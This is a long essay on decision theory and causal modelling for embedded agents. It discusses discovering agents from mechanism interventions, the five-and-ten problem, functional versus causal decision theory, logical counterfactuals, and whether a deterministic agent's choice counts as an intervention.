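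An agent, on this definition, is a system that would change its policy if its acts affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

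### The mouse on the ice

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U, where D is the decision, X the mouse's position and U its utility.

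For each of these three variables, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable, which represents the rule by which the original variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism is p for X, q for U, and the mouse's decision rule for D. The operation do(X=right) puts the mouse on the right-hand square without changing p, whereas an intervention on X's mechanism changes p.

The difference is clearest when the mouse plays many rounds and learns from the earlier ones. An experimenter who changes a mechanism changes it in every round, so the mouse has time to adapt. An ordinary intervention happens in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't prepare for it. To measure the decision rule, the experimenter watches many rounds after the learning has settled.

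With the original settings, a mouse that goes right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Changing either parameter reverses the odds:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Rule the mouse learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |

When the experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse's rule changes, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Changing the ice also changes the rule, so a second arrow runs from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. No arrows run the other way, because retraining the mouse affects neither the ice nor the cheese.

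### How the procedure labels a decision

The general test for whether W is a direct cause of V is leave-one-out discovery. The experimenter sets every variable except V, then varies only W. If V responds under at least one combination of the other settings, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. The experimenter repeats this for every pair of variables, including mechanisms.

Two arrows now lead into the mouse's decision rule, although the mouse cares about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. To separate what an agent wants from the means of getting it, Kenton and colleagues define a terminal arrow. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

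1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has made W's direct effects ignore W.
2. V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter has made V's direct effects ignore V.

The arrow from the cheese passes both tests, because U has no effects to disconnect and a mouse whose choice no longer affects its position has no reason to adapt to anything. The arrow from the ice fails the first test, because a mouse whose position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese stops caring how slippery the floor is. A variable counts as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and otherwise as a chance variable. The procedure therefore identifies D as the decision and U as the utility without being given those labels.

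Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct graph with the correct labels under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, joined by paths from decisions to utilities, and no group belongs to two agents.
2. Agents know about every change to the mechanisms and choose what maximises their expected utility in every situation.
3. An agent breaks ties in a fixed order, so it never switches between equally good rules for no reason.
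4. Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function of its direct causes.

The theorem assumes that the chosen variables have a correct graph, and shows that experiments can recover it. This answers the objection that the modeller assumes the graph, because the modeller's opinion about the arrows no longer matters. But the theorem's assumptions are strong. The fifth gives the experimenter almost unlimited control, and the second excludes agents that choose badly.

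### A plausible graph with the wrong incentives

The labels on a graph's nodes can matter as much as its arrows, as in an actor-critic system, a learning program with two parts. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state of the world S and through it the reward R. The critic produces Q, a list of predicted rewards, one for each action. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for the action it chooses, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is the negative squared error of that prediction, W = −(R − Y)².

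In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out to the group that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as its only agent. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, gives the rule that an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. Neither S nor R lies on a path from Q to W, so the drawing implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, though in any practical sense it is trying to influence both.

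The experiments show that the drawing is wrong. If the experimenter changes how the actor's utility depends on its action and the critic's list, the actor changes its rule, and the arrow from the mechanism of Y to the mechanism of A turns out to be terminal. A is therefore also a decision, and the system has two agents. The incentive rule was made for graphs with one agent, so it doesn't apply here. Kenton and colleagues also describe a coarser graph that leaves out the critic and treats the system as one agent choosing A for the sake of R. In that graph the rule gives the expected answer, that the system has an incentive to control both the state and the reward.

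### The same experiments on the two bills

Leave-one-out discovery can show which of the two drawings of the five-and-ten problem is right. The experimenter leaves the agent's code alone, moves the agent's hand to the five and then to the ten, and counts the money each time. If the payment changes with the hand's position, drawing I, which has an arrow from act to payoff, is right. If a clerk determines the payment by running a second copy of the code, the payment stays the same and drawing II is right. The test works even if the hand always follows the code when nobody interferes.

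But the experimenter has to know that "setting A" means moving the hand. Kenton and colleagues state that a causal model needs a specified procedure for measuring and setting each variable, including the mechanisms, and that its causal relationships are ill-defined otherwise. Suppose the experimenter instead sets A in the clerk's arrangement by overwriting the number that the clerk's copy has just computed. The payment then changes, so the experimenter draws the arrow that moving the hand ruled out. The text of the two programs specifies neither procedure.

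Finding out whether the act is a decision takes a different experiment, in which the experimenter changes the payoff rule and sees whether the agent's rule changes too. A fixed program may not respond. Suppose A contains a quotation of the world program, and the experimenter replaces the actual world program with one that pays nothing for the five. A still reasons about the quoted program and returns 5.

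Kenton and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it is not an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that the process that trains a policy is an agent, but the finished policy, which no longer updates, generally isn't. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would then be the programmer's design process. That may be a sensible way to assign responsibility for the five dollars, but the puzzle was about how A should reason, and the programmer never proved that taking the ten pays nothing.

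Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, doubts that a physical system comes already divided into mechanisms and ordinary variables, and asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, answers that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat does from its designers. He hopes to characterise "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning them, and points out that repeated play provides a natural way to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. A gambler's policy in the second round depends on the payout rule because the gambler saw what happened in the first. Leaving the first round out of the graph turns this dependence into a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Program A takes no input and remembers no earlier round, so such an arrow can't be derived for it in this way.

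One could also treat the proof search itself as the thing that adapts, and supply it with the text of a new world program for each trial. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, with a long enough search and payoffs of 0, 5 or 10, then behaves as follows:

| Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | takes the five |
| 0 | 10 | takes the ten |
| 5 | 5 | takes the five |
| 0 | 0 | takes the ten |

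The agent takes the five whenever the five pays anything, because the argument from Löb's theorem then works: taking the five makes "if I take the ten, I get nothing" vacuously true. If the five pays nothing, a sound system can't prove that the five pays more than the ten, so the agent takes the ten by default.

This agent does respond to the payoff rule, but the arrow fails the second test. In the last two rows the act makes no difference to the payoff, so an agent that responded only to the consequences of its acts would do the same in both. This agent switches, so the procedure labels its act a chance variable. That is a rather good diagnosis, because the procedure detects from behaviour alone that something other than consequences drives the choice. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the agent that made the problem famous, which violates the assumption that agents choose what is best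 for them.

### Who carries out the experiments

Roman Leventov, responding to Kenton and colleagues on LessWrong, objects that algorithms don't execute themselves, so it matters which physical system performs the interventions. Leventov regards a mechanism as a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can set it and it can be observed only through the variable it governs. Leventov adds that an agent capable of reflection may change its policy after a single event, which makes a surprise in one round harder to distinguish from a lasting change of rule. In the same discussion, Everitt says that the experiments need only be possible in principle, because they make clear what a graph claims even if no one runs them.

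That seems a fair answer for an engineer looking at two bills on a table, since anyone can see how to jog an arm. It helps the agent less, because while the agent is still working out what its decision rule will return, it can't also hold that rule fixed, move its hand contrary to the rule and watch what happens. Kenton and colleagues recommend thought experiments for settling a graph, but to imagine the result of moving its hand to the five, the agent must already know whether the payment depends on where its hand goes.

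Statisticians have recently stated the need for an outsider explicitly. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) find it hard to defend the usual requirement that every variable have a well-defined intervention. (The first author is Guilherme Soares, not Nate Soares.) They define interventions only on the treatment whose effect they want to know. They don't define an intervening agent, and require only that it lie outside the causal system, so that nothing in the system can change its behaviour. An embedded agent can't meet that condition if the system includes the agent's code.

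Soares and colleagues also suggest how one could learn about a graph when nobody can run a trial in the case at hand. Suppose one hospital has only records of ordinary practice, while similar hospitals have also run randomised trials. They use the similar hospitals to learn how far patterns in ordinary records can be trusted as a guide to the effects of treatment, then apply the result to the hospital without trials. They call this grounding. An agent whose hand never slips could likewise learn from agents whose hands did slip that the banknote taken determines the money received. Someone still has to judge which cases are similar enough to learn from, and payment by a clerk can't be told apart from payment by banknote if no hand has slipped.

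### Whether the choice of variables makes the graph arbitrary

Every experiment so far began with a list of variables that the procedure doesn't supply. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this. They call a choice of variables a frame, and say that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" have meaning only relative to a frame. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm as finding agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

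In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or not. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is its utility. These results don't contradict one another. In the first graph, the thermometer's mechanism is the rule that turns blueprints into thermometers. In the graph without the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometer gets made, and unlike that rule, it depends on what counts as a correct reading.

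Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and they argue that each of these properties depends on a frame. The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A fixed policy adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the policy counts. They rely on *Discovering Agents* for the claim about originating actions. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they leave open whether some principle, such as predictive usefulness, could guide it. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet defined a frame formally.

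"Arbitrary" seems too strong. If two frames give different verdicts, a modeller has to choose between them, but it doesn't follow that nothing can guide the choice or that the verdicts within each frame are arbitrary. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) accept that the division between variables inside a model and background factors outside it is "agent-specific". In their example, a doctor who can read a patient's DNA will include it in the model and a doctor who can't read it will not, and they say neither has the "right" view of reality.

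Yet in one of their own examples, which treatment is better doesn't depend on the observer. In a clinic, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, 40 per cent of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, and 30 per cent if everyone got treatment 1. An observer who can't see the patients' ages finds that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5 per cent of those on treatment 1 do, because the doctors give treatment 0 only to people too old to recover. That observer has a different model from the doctors, but if both ran a randomised trial, both would find that treatment 0 is better.

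One can also check frames against each other. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) specify how the variables and interventions of a detailed model translate into those of a coarser one. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if, after translation, both models give the same probabilities for every intervention that has a translation. They prove that the single-agent graph of the actor-critic system is a valid abstraction of the two-agent graph, so the two frames give the same predictions for those interventions even though they differ in the number of agents.

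The same framework limits how easily a modeller can create agents by redrawing the graph. Any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, because whatever it does is then optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this description makes no false predictions but no informative ones either, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They prove that a coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed mechanisms behind it respond to anything, the coarse model preserves every distinction among the variable's direct causes, and every coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart. This result is only a first step, but it supports Zachary Kenton's expectation, voiced in the discussion of the summary by Kenton and colleagues, that merging variables may change the number of agents and the labels but probably not whether there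 is any agency at all. *Discovering Agents* is more cautious and allows that the level of detail may affect whether agents are found.

In the five-and-ten problem, the arrow is therefore not arbitrary, even though it is relative to a frame. Once the modellers agree on what A stands for, they can find out by experiment which graph is wrong. The agent still has to know which intervention corresponds to its choice, and it can't learn that from the experiment.

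When A stands for the hand, the procedure finds no decision in the clerk's arrangement, because no path leads from the hand to the payoff. Kenton and colleagues report a similar failure in a game where the first agent's act affects only the second agent's payoff, while the second agent's act affects both payoffs. The first agent's decision rule still affects its own payoff, because the second agent responds to that rule. But the procedure tests only for effects of the act, so it labels the first agent's act a chance variable and fails to detect the agent.

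## Intervening on the policy or the program instead of the act

If a clerk pays whatever a second copy of the agent's code outputs, moving the agent's hand doesn't change the payment, but a different output from the code would change both the hand and the payment. This suggests that the agent should ask what would happen if its program gave a different output everywhere it runs. Functional decision theory makes this a general rule, and its standard statement is *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

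Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, though neither display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. Coincidence isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Subjunctive dependence does include ordinary causation, as when a scribe copies the Paris calculator's display and would have written something else if it had shown something else.

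A causal decision theorist imagines a different act and changes whatever that act causes, while a functional decision theorist imagines a different output of the decision function and changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output.

### Three formulas for expected payoff

Let A be the act, R the decision rule that produces it, and O whatever the agent has observed before acting. In this notation, MacDermott and colleagues give each theory a formula for the expected payoff:

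```
Evidential:   E[U | A=a, O=o]
Causal:       E[U | do(A=a), O=o]
Functional:   E[U | do(R=r)]
```

The causal and functional formulas disagree about Newcomb's problem. The causal formula sets the act, which doesn't change the contents of the closed box, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The functional formula sets the rule, which also changes the prediction, because the predictor based it on the rule. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff under the functional formula is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) makes a similar distinction for games with several players. It separates fixing an act from fixing the rule behind it, and specifies which players see each change before they choose their own rules.

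The functional formula also leaves out O. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects that the agent, seeing it there, will take that box alone. An agent that conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes, while one that follows the functional formula leaves the thousand behind. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory of this kind "updateless". Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists such counterintuitive verdicts as one of the theory's two main problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes almost never see the million. The dispute doesn't affect the five-and-ten problem, where the agent observes nothing before it chooses.

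### Two graphs of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's opponent has identical source code. Soares and Fallenstein use a version in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A causal decision theorist assigns a fixed probability p to the twin cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. But two copies of one deterministic program can't choose differently, so the agent can only get 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

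MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of this game. With R′ and A′ for the twin's rule and act, their paths to the agent's payoff are:

```
Physical graph:        S → R → A → U
                       S → R′ → A′ → U

Logical-causal graph:  R → A → U
                       R → R′ → A′ → U
```

The graphs differ in what it means to set R. In the physical graph, R is the compiled program on the agent's own machine. Setting it to "cooperate" changes that program but not the twin's, so the agent still does better by defecting. In the logical-causal graph, setting R changes how the source code compiles everywhere, so the twin's program changes too and the agent cooperates.

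An agent that sets its rule in the physical graph therefore defects, just like one that sets its act. The do-operator works the same way in both graphs, and the arrow from R to R′ changes the recommendation.

### The two bills with the output as a variable

In drawing II, the graph without an arrow from act to payoff, setting the act made the two bills tie. Let F be the output of the agent's code. The same arrangement becomes:

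```
S := s10
F := the output of running S
A := F
U := F
```

The intervention do(F=5) deletes the second equation and gives A=5 and U=5, and do(F=10) gives A=10 and U=10. The results are the same if the code is s5. The sentence "If I take the five, I get ten dollars" no longer follows, and the agent takes the ten.

In Drawing I, the payoff depends on the act, so U := A replaces U := F, and the two interventions give the same payoffs. The agent therefore no longer needs to know whether its hand or the clerk determines the payment. This is an advantage over setting the act, when the agent had to know this.

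Using a single variable F, however, assumes that it stands for the result on both the agent's machine and the clerk's copy. Suppose F stands only for the result on the agent's machine. The clerk's copy then needs its own variable, F′ := the output of running S, and the payoff is U := F′. Then do(F=5) leaves the payment at ten dollars, and the tie returns. This is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma again, with the clerk's copy as the twin. The modeller no longer has to choose between drawings I and II but must decide whether the two runs share a variable.

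MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether they condition or intervene, in which kind of graph, and on the act or the rule. The last column below applies their classification to the clerk:

| Theory | What the agent does to evaluate an option | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Two bills, paid by a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | conditions on the act | takes both | cooperates | takes the ten |
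| Causal | sets the act in a physical graph | takes both | defects | tie |
| Updateful functional | sets the act in a logical-causal graph | takes both | cooperates | takes the ten |
| Updateless evidential | conditions on the rule | takes one | cooperates | takes the ten |
| Updateless causal | sets the rule in a physical graph | takes one | defects | tie |
| Functional | sets the rule in a logical-causal graph | takes one | cooperates | takes the ten |

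The entries for the two evidential theories assume that the agent is still unsure what it will do. In the updateful functional theory, an arrow runs from the act to the rule, so setting the act also changes what the clerk's copy outputs.

### What changes along with the output

If the agent's code is s10, then F=5 contradicts arithmetic. Setting the act led to a similar contradiction, but the modeller could avoid it by letting A stand for a hand movement, since a hand might slip. This doesn't work for F, because a hardware fault can change what a machine displays but not the correct output of s10. Yudkowsky and Soares say the "main drawback" of their theory relative to causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

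The main difficulty is deciding which other facts change. Suppose two clerks don't run the agent's code. The first has read s10, proved that it outputs 10, and written "pay 10" on a slip of paper. The second pays everyone ten dollars and has written the same words. If s10 output 5, the first clerk should presumably have written "pay 5", while the second should still have written "pay 10". But we can prove by arithmetic that the number on each slip equals the output of s10, so we can't use that equality to tell which slip depends on the code. To draw the arrow correctly, we have to know how each clerk arrived at the number.

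Soares and Fallenstein explain why a logical graph is harder to build than a causal one. For a causal graph, the modeller has to find the agent's act among the transistors. For a logical graph, the modeller also has to recognise the agent's algorithm wherever it runs, even if someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it.

Finding every exact copy of the agent's algorithm would not be enough, because other algorithms can be partly correlated with it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. Only a graph that includes the partial dependence gives that answer. An algorithm may also be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, for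 instance because it uses a rough model of the agent's behaviour.

The direction of the arrows can also be unclear. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, in which a human and a proof-searching agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so they write 9 and trust the agent to predict this and write 1, which it does. The agent's number clearly depends on the human's. But the human wrote 9 because of a belief about how the agent's algorithm would respond, so one could also argue for an arrow from the algorithm to the human's number.

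Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic program output something other than what it outputs, and how that failure would affect other statements. They are not sure these questions are meaningful.

### How an agent could learn a logical graph

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally have an operator, true(φ), that turns an agent's beliefs into a description of how things would be if the sentence φ were true. They don't know how to define one, so they give the agent a graph of logical dependencies as an input, just as a causal decision theorist starts with a causal graph. The agent then applies Pearl's do-operator to the variable for its own output. The agent can have this variable without knowing its value, so the self-reference causes no problem.

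This procedure works only if the graph is accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not yet clear how to construct such a graph, or whether Pearl's framework is suitable for the task. They call learning these dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for functional decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Soares say that fully specifying the theory requires an account of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

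The relocation argument is therefore stronger here than it was for the causal graph. An experimenter could check drawing II by jogging the agent's arm, but can't make s10 output 5 to see what the clerk pays. Replacing s10 with s5 in both places would test a different program, and the experimenter would have to decide which copies to replace before running the test.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that functional decision theory has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what the theory requires it to know. Updateful functional decision theory has the same problem, but the evidential and causal theories don't. The probabilities that evidential decision theory needs can be estimated from records of similar agents, and those that causal decision theory needs can be estimated from randomised trials. For updateless causal decision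 theory, the experimenter randomly assigns rules rather than acts.

They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probable substitute. An agent using it computes E[U | R=r], which it can estimate from records. They think the theory recommends the same choices as functional decision theory except in problems that may not be well defined. Their example of such a problem is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless.

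For the two bills, the records would show that agents whose code outputs 10 receive ten dollars and agents whose code outputs 5 receive five, whoever makes the payment. This helps an agent that has not yet worked out its own output. But if the agent knows that its code outputs 5, any rule that outputs 10 has probability zero, and the formula again gives 0/0. Soares and Fallenstein foresaw this difficulty for any version of the theory that conditions on a program's output.

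### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

Kocurek argues that most agents can follow functional decision theory without supposing anything impossible. For comparison, the number of planets could have been seven, although eight could not have been seven, because "the number of planets" would then have referred to seven. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm the agent would have had. On this reading, "my algorithm outputs 5" could have been true even if the agent actually runs s10. Schwarz's proposal that the agent suppose it is a different kind of agent relies on the same possibility.

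Kocurek thinks this reading is appropriate for people, who rarely know what algorithm they use. The impossible supposition becomes relevant when an agent is certain which function it runs and would remain certain under that supposition. Kocurek grants that this may be true of artificial agents that can read their source code. The agent in the five-and-ten problem can read its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They object that the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicted its actual function had predicted the other one. This seems easy when the clerk copied the agent's code, because a different agent would have given the clerk different code to copy. But suppose the two programs were written independently and compute the same function. Replacing the agent's program then leaves the clerk's unchanged,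 and the tie returns. In functional decision theory, both programs depend on one function, whatever their history. The possible supposition therefore gives the same answers as functional decision theory when the copies have a common origin, but not always when they don't.

Kocurek also argues that impossible suppositions are more workable than critics think. Some philosophers evaluate them by ranking impossible worlds by similarity to the actual one. Others add variables for mathematical facts to causal models. Schwarz worried that such suppositions violate the laws of probability. If we suppose a contradiction, a sentence and its negation both seem to get probability 1, although their probabilities should add to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent's "not" may differ from the "not" in the probability axioms, so the axioms can still hold.

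Kocurek favours treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To find out what would follow if s10 output 5, one looks for interpretations that make "s10 outputs 5" true and checks what else they make true. Kocurek admits that only some interpretations are reasonable and that the context determines which. For the two slips, a reasonable interpretation would have to change the number on the first slip but not on the second, and the modeller still has to supply that distinction.

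### Reasoning from known falsehoods

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because people already reason well about impossible things. For example, they say, mathematicians can comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This example is only partly convincing, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true and so can treat both answers as open. An agent that has already proved what its code outputs can't do that.

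Soares and Fallenstein give a better example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and much internet encryption would fail. That conditional would still seem right after someone proved that P does not equal NP. Yet in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, so we would have no formal rule for preferring it to "if P equalled NP, encryption would be safe".

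The agent may also need much less than a general theory. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it only has to work out how things such as a predictor's forecast would change with its output, and people handle that fairly well. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) says that researchers know how to respect logical dependencies in many simple cases, though not in general. The choice between the two bills is surely one of the simple cases, since anyone who reads the world program can see that the payment should change with the agent's output. That is good evidence that a method exists, but it doesn't show how to program it.

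Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal decision theorists have a similar problem. A deterministic agent can't act differently any more than its function can have a different output, so an objection to "controlling" the output applies equally to controlling the act. This seems correct, but it doesn't explain how to find the right logical graph.

Other proposals try to avoid impossible suppositions. *Clarifying logical counterfactuals* recommends erasing information until more than one act is consistent with what remains. In the five-and-ten problem, one could erase the text of the agent program but keep the fact that the payoff equals the program's output. Both acts are then possible, and each bill pays its face value. If one erased the agent's text but kept the text of the clerk's copy, the payment would stay at ten dollars whichever bill the agent took. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game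 theory* also avoids counterpossibles, and it gives no abstract definition of when two algorithms are the same.

Formal work continues, including in logic with *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). Meulemans and colleagues avoid logical graphs by letting embedded agents treat their own deliberation as evidence about similar agents, which can lead copies to cooperate in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. They define an "embedded equilibrium", a stable pattern of behaviour in which agents take their actual similarities into account. This formally describes how copies can coordinate, but an agent still can't use evidence about similar agents to assign a value to an act it is certain it won't take.

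Sjölander complains that decision theorists often use causal diagrams as informal aids rather than as mathematical objects, and proposes structural equations as a remedy. The complaint applies even more to logical-causal graphs, because although one can write U := F as a structural equation, there is no agreed procedure for setting F to a value that arithmetic rules out.

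## Whether a deterministic agent may treat its own choice as an outside intervention

Causal decision theory deletes the equation that makes the agent's act follow from its code, then sets the act directly. This avoids setting the program's output to a value that arithmetic rules out. An experimenter who pushes the agent's hand towards the ten overrides the deleted equation, but an agent that decides to take the ten does not, because the equation describes how it decides. The agent therefore needs a reason to treat its own choice as an intervention from outside the causal graph.

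### Choosing as a kind of intervening

Those who say an agent may treat its choice this way usually argue that to choose is to intervene. In 1994, Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* argued that causal and evidential decision theorists mostly disagree about which event to condition on. One can condition on an event E, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, or on a separate event I, an action to bring E about. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extended this proposal in 2016.

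In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern reconstructs the argument for treating one's own choice as an intervention. Let I be an extra cause of the act that can set the act to any value and that nothing else in the graph causes. By the causal Markov condition, two variables are correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent already knows about something they both affect. An agent with no such knowledge should therefore treat I as independent of everything its act doesn't affect. In Newcomb's problem, intervening to take only the opaque box is then no evidence that it is full, so even the evidential formula recommends taking both boxes. In the five-and-ten problem, conditioning on I=10 gives ten dollars, as it did with Pearl's extra cause F.

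A player in Newcomb's problem has little reason to believe that they are intervening, since the predictor nearly always foresees what people like them will do. Stern describes how someone could still defend treating the choice as an intervention. On this defence, a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the graph, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The player should therefore choose as if intervening, however unlikely they think that is. This lets an agent conclude "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars", but it makes the absence of arrows pointing to the choice part of the definition of a choice.

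The argument also has a gap, which Stern found and Schwarz illustrates with numbers in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two hypotheses about an intervention and a good outcome that the intervention doesn't cause. The intervention and the outcome each have a 90 per cent chance on the first hypothesis and a 10 per cent chance on the second, and they are independent on both. But intervening is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of the outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent would then intervene because of this correlation, even though intervening does nothing to bring about the outcome.

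Stern closes the gap by requiring that, just before a genuine choice, every option has the same chance. If the intervention has a 50 per cent chance under both hypotheses, it is evidence for neither, and the probability of the outcome stays at 0.5. Stern leaves open whether real choices meet this requirement. A deterministic program never makes a genuine choice by this standard, because a program that returns 5 has a chance of 1 of taking the five from the moment someone runs it.

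### Choices with no outside cause

Schwarz thinks that decision theory should not depend on an agent's choices being free from causation. An intervention on a variable needs an error term, which stands for the influences on the variable that the graph leaves out. Suppose the causes of the player's choice in Newcomb's problem fully determine it, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it has imperfect access to those causes. Then there is no error term and nothing that could count as an intervention, yet the player still has to choose. Robots also face decisions, and almost nobody believes that they have free will that escapes causation.

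Where an error term does exist, the agent may not control it. Schwarz imagines random electrical fluctuations in the player's muscles that sometimes make the player take one box. These qualify as interventions in the technical sense, but they don't respond to anything the player wants or believes. Likewise, a motor fault that closes the agent's hand on the ten shows what the ten is worth without being the agent's decision.

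Psychologists use a less demanding test. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal intervention as one that has no cause among the variables under study, directly affects its target, and affects later variables only through that target. They note that people's intentional actions often meet these conditions. They add that a person's own causal model determines which intervention the person makes, a fact the standard formalism leaves out.

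By this test, a deterministic agent can sometimes treat its choice as an intervention. In drawing I, where the payoff depends on the act, neither the act nor the payoff causes the code. The code affects the act directly and the payoff only through the act. Replacing s5 with s10 is therefore an intervention on the act, and it gives the same payoff as cutting the arrow. In drawing II the code also affects the payoff directly, so the same replacement fails the test. Passing the test is the best justification for cutting the arrow. This justification involves no claim about freedom, but it does require knowing that drawing I is right.

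Schwarz would do without interventions. The agent lists hypotheses about what each act would lead to, uses ordinary conditional probabilities within each hypothesis, and averages the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each hypothesis is. For the two bills, the hypothesis "each bill pays its face value" gives the right answer. But if the hypothesis also includes the text of s5, taking the ten has probability zero under it, and the formula gives 0/0 again. The agent can therefore do without interventions only if its hypotheses leave out its code.

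### Deliberating without predicting

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn would also leave the arrow out, but because they hold that an agent should assign no probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about. One argument for this view is that an agent already certain it won't take the ten has nothing left to deliberate about. Another concerns bets, which are a standard way to measure probabilities.

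Suppose an agent is about to take the ten when someone offers it a ticket that pays $20 if it takes the five. With the ticket, taking the five brings $25 and taking the ten brings $10, so the agent will pay up to $15 for the ticket and then take the five. It will pay this much because the ticket changes its incentives. The price therefore doesn't measure how likely the agent thought it was to take the five before the offer, although paying $15 for a chance of $20 would normally indicate 75 per cent confidence.

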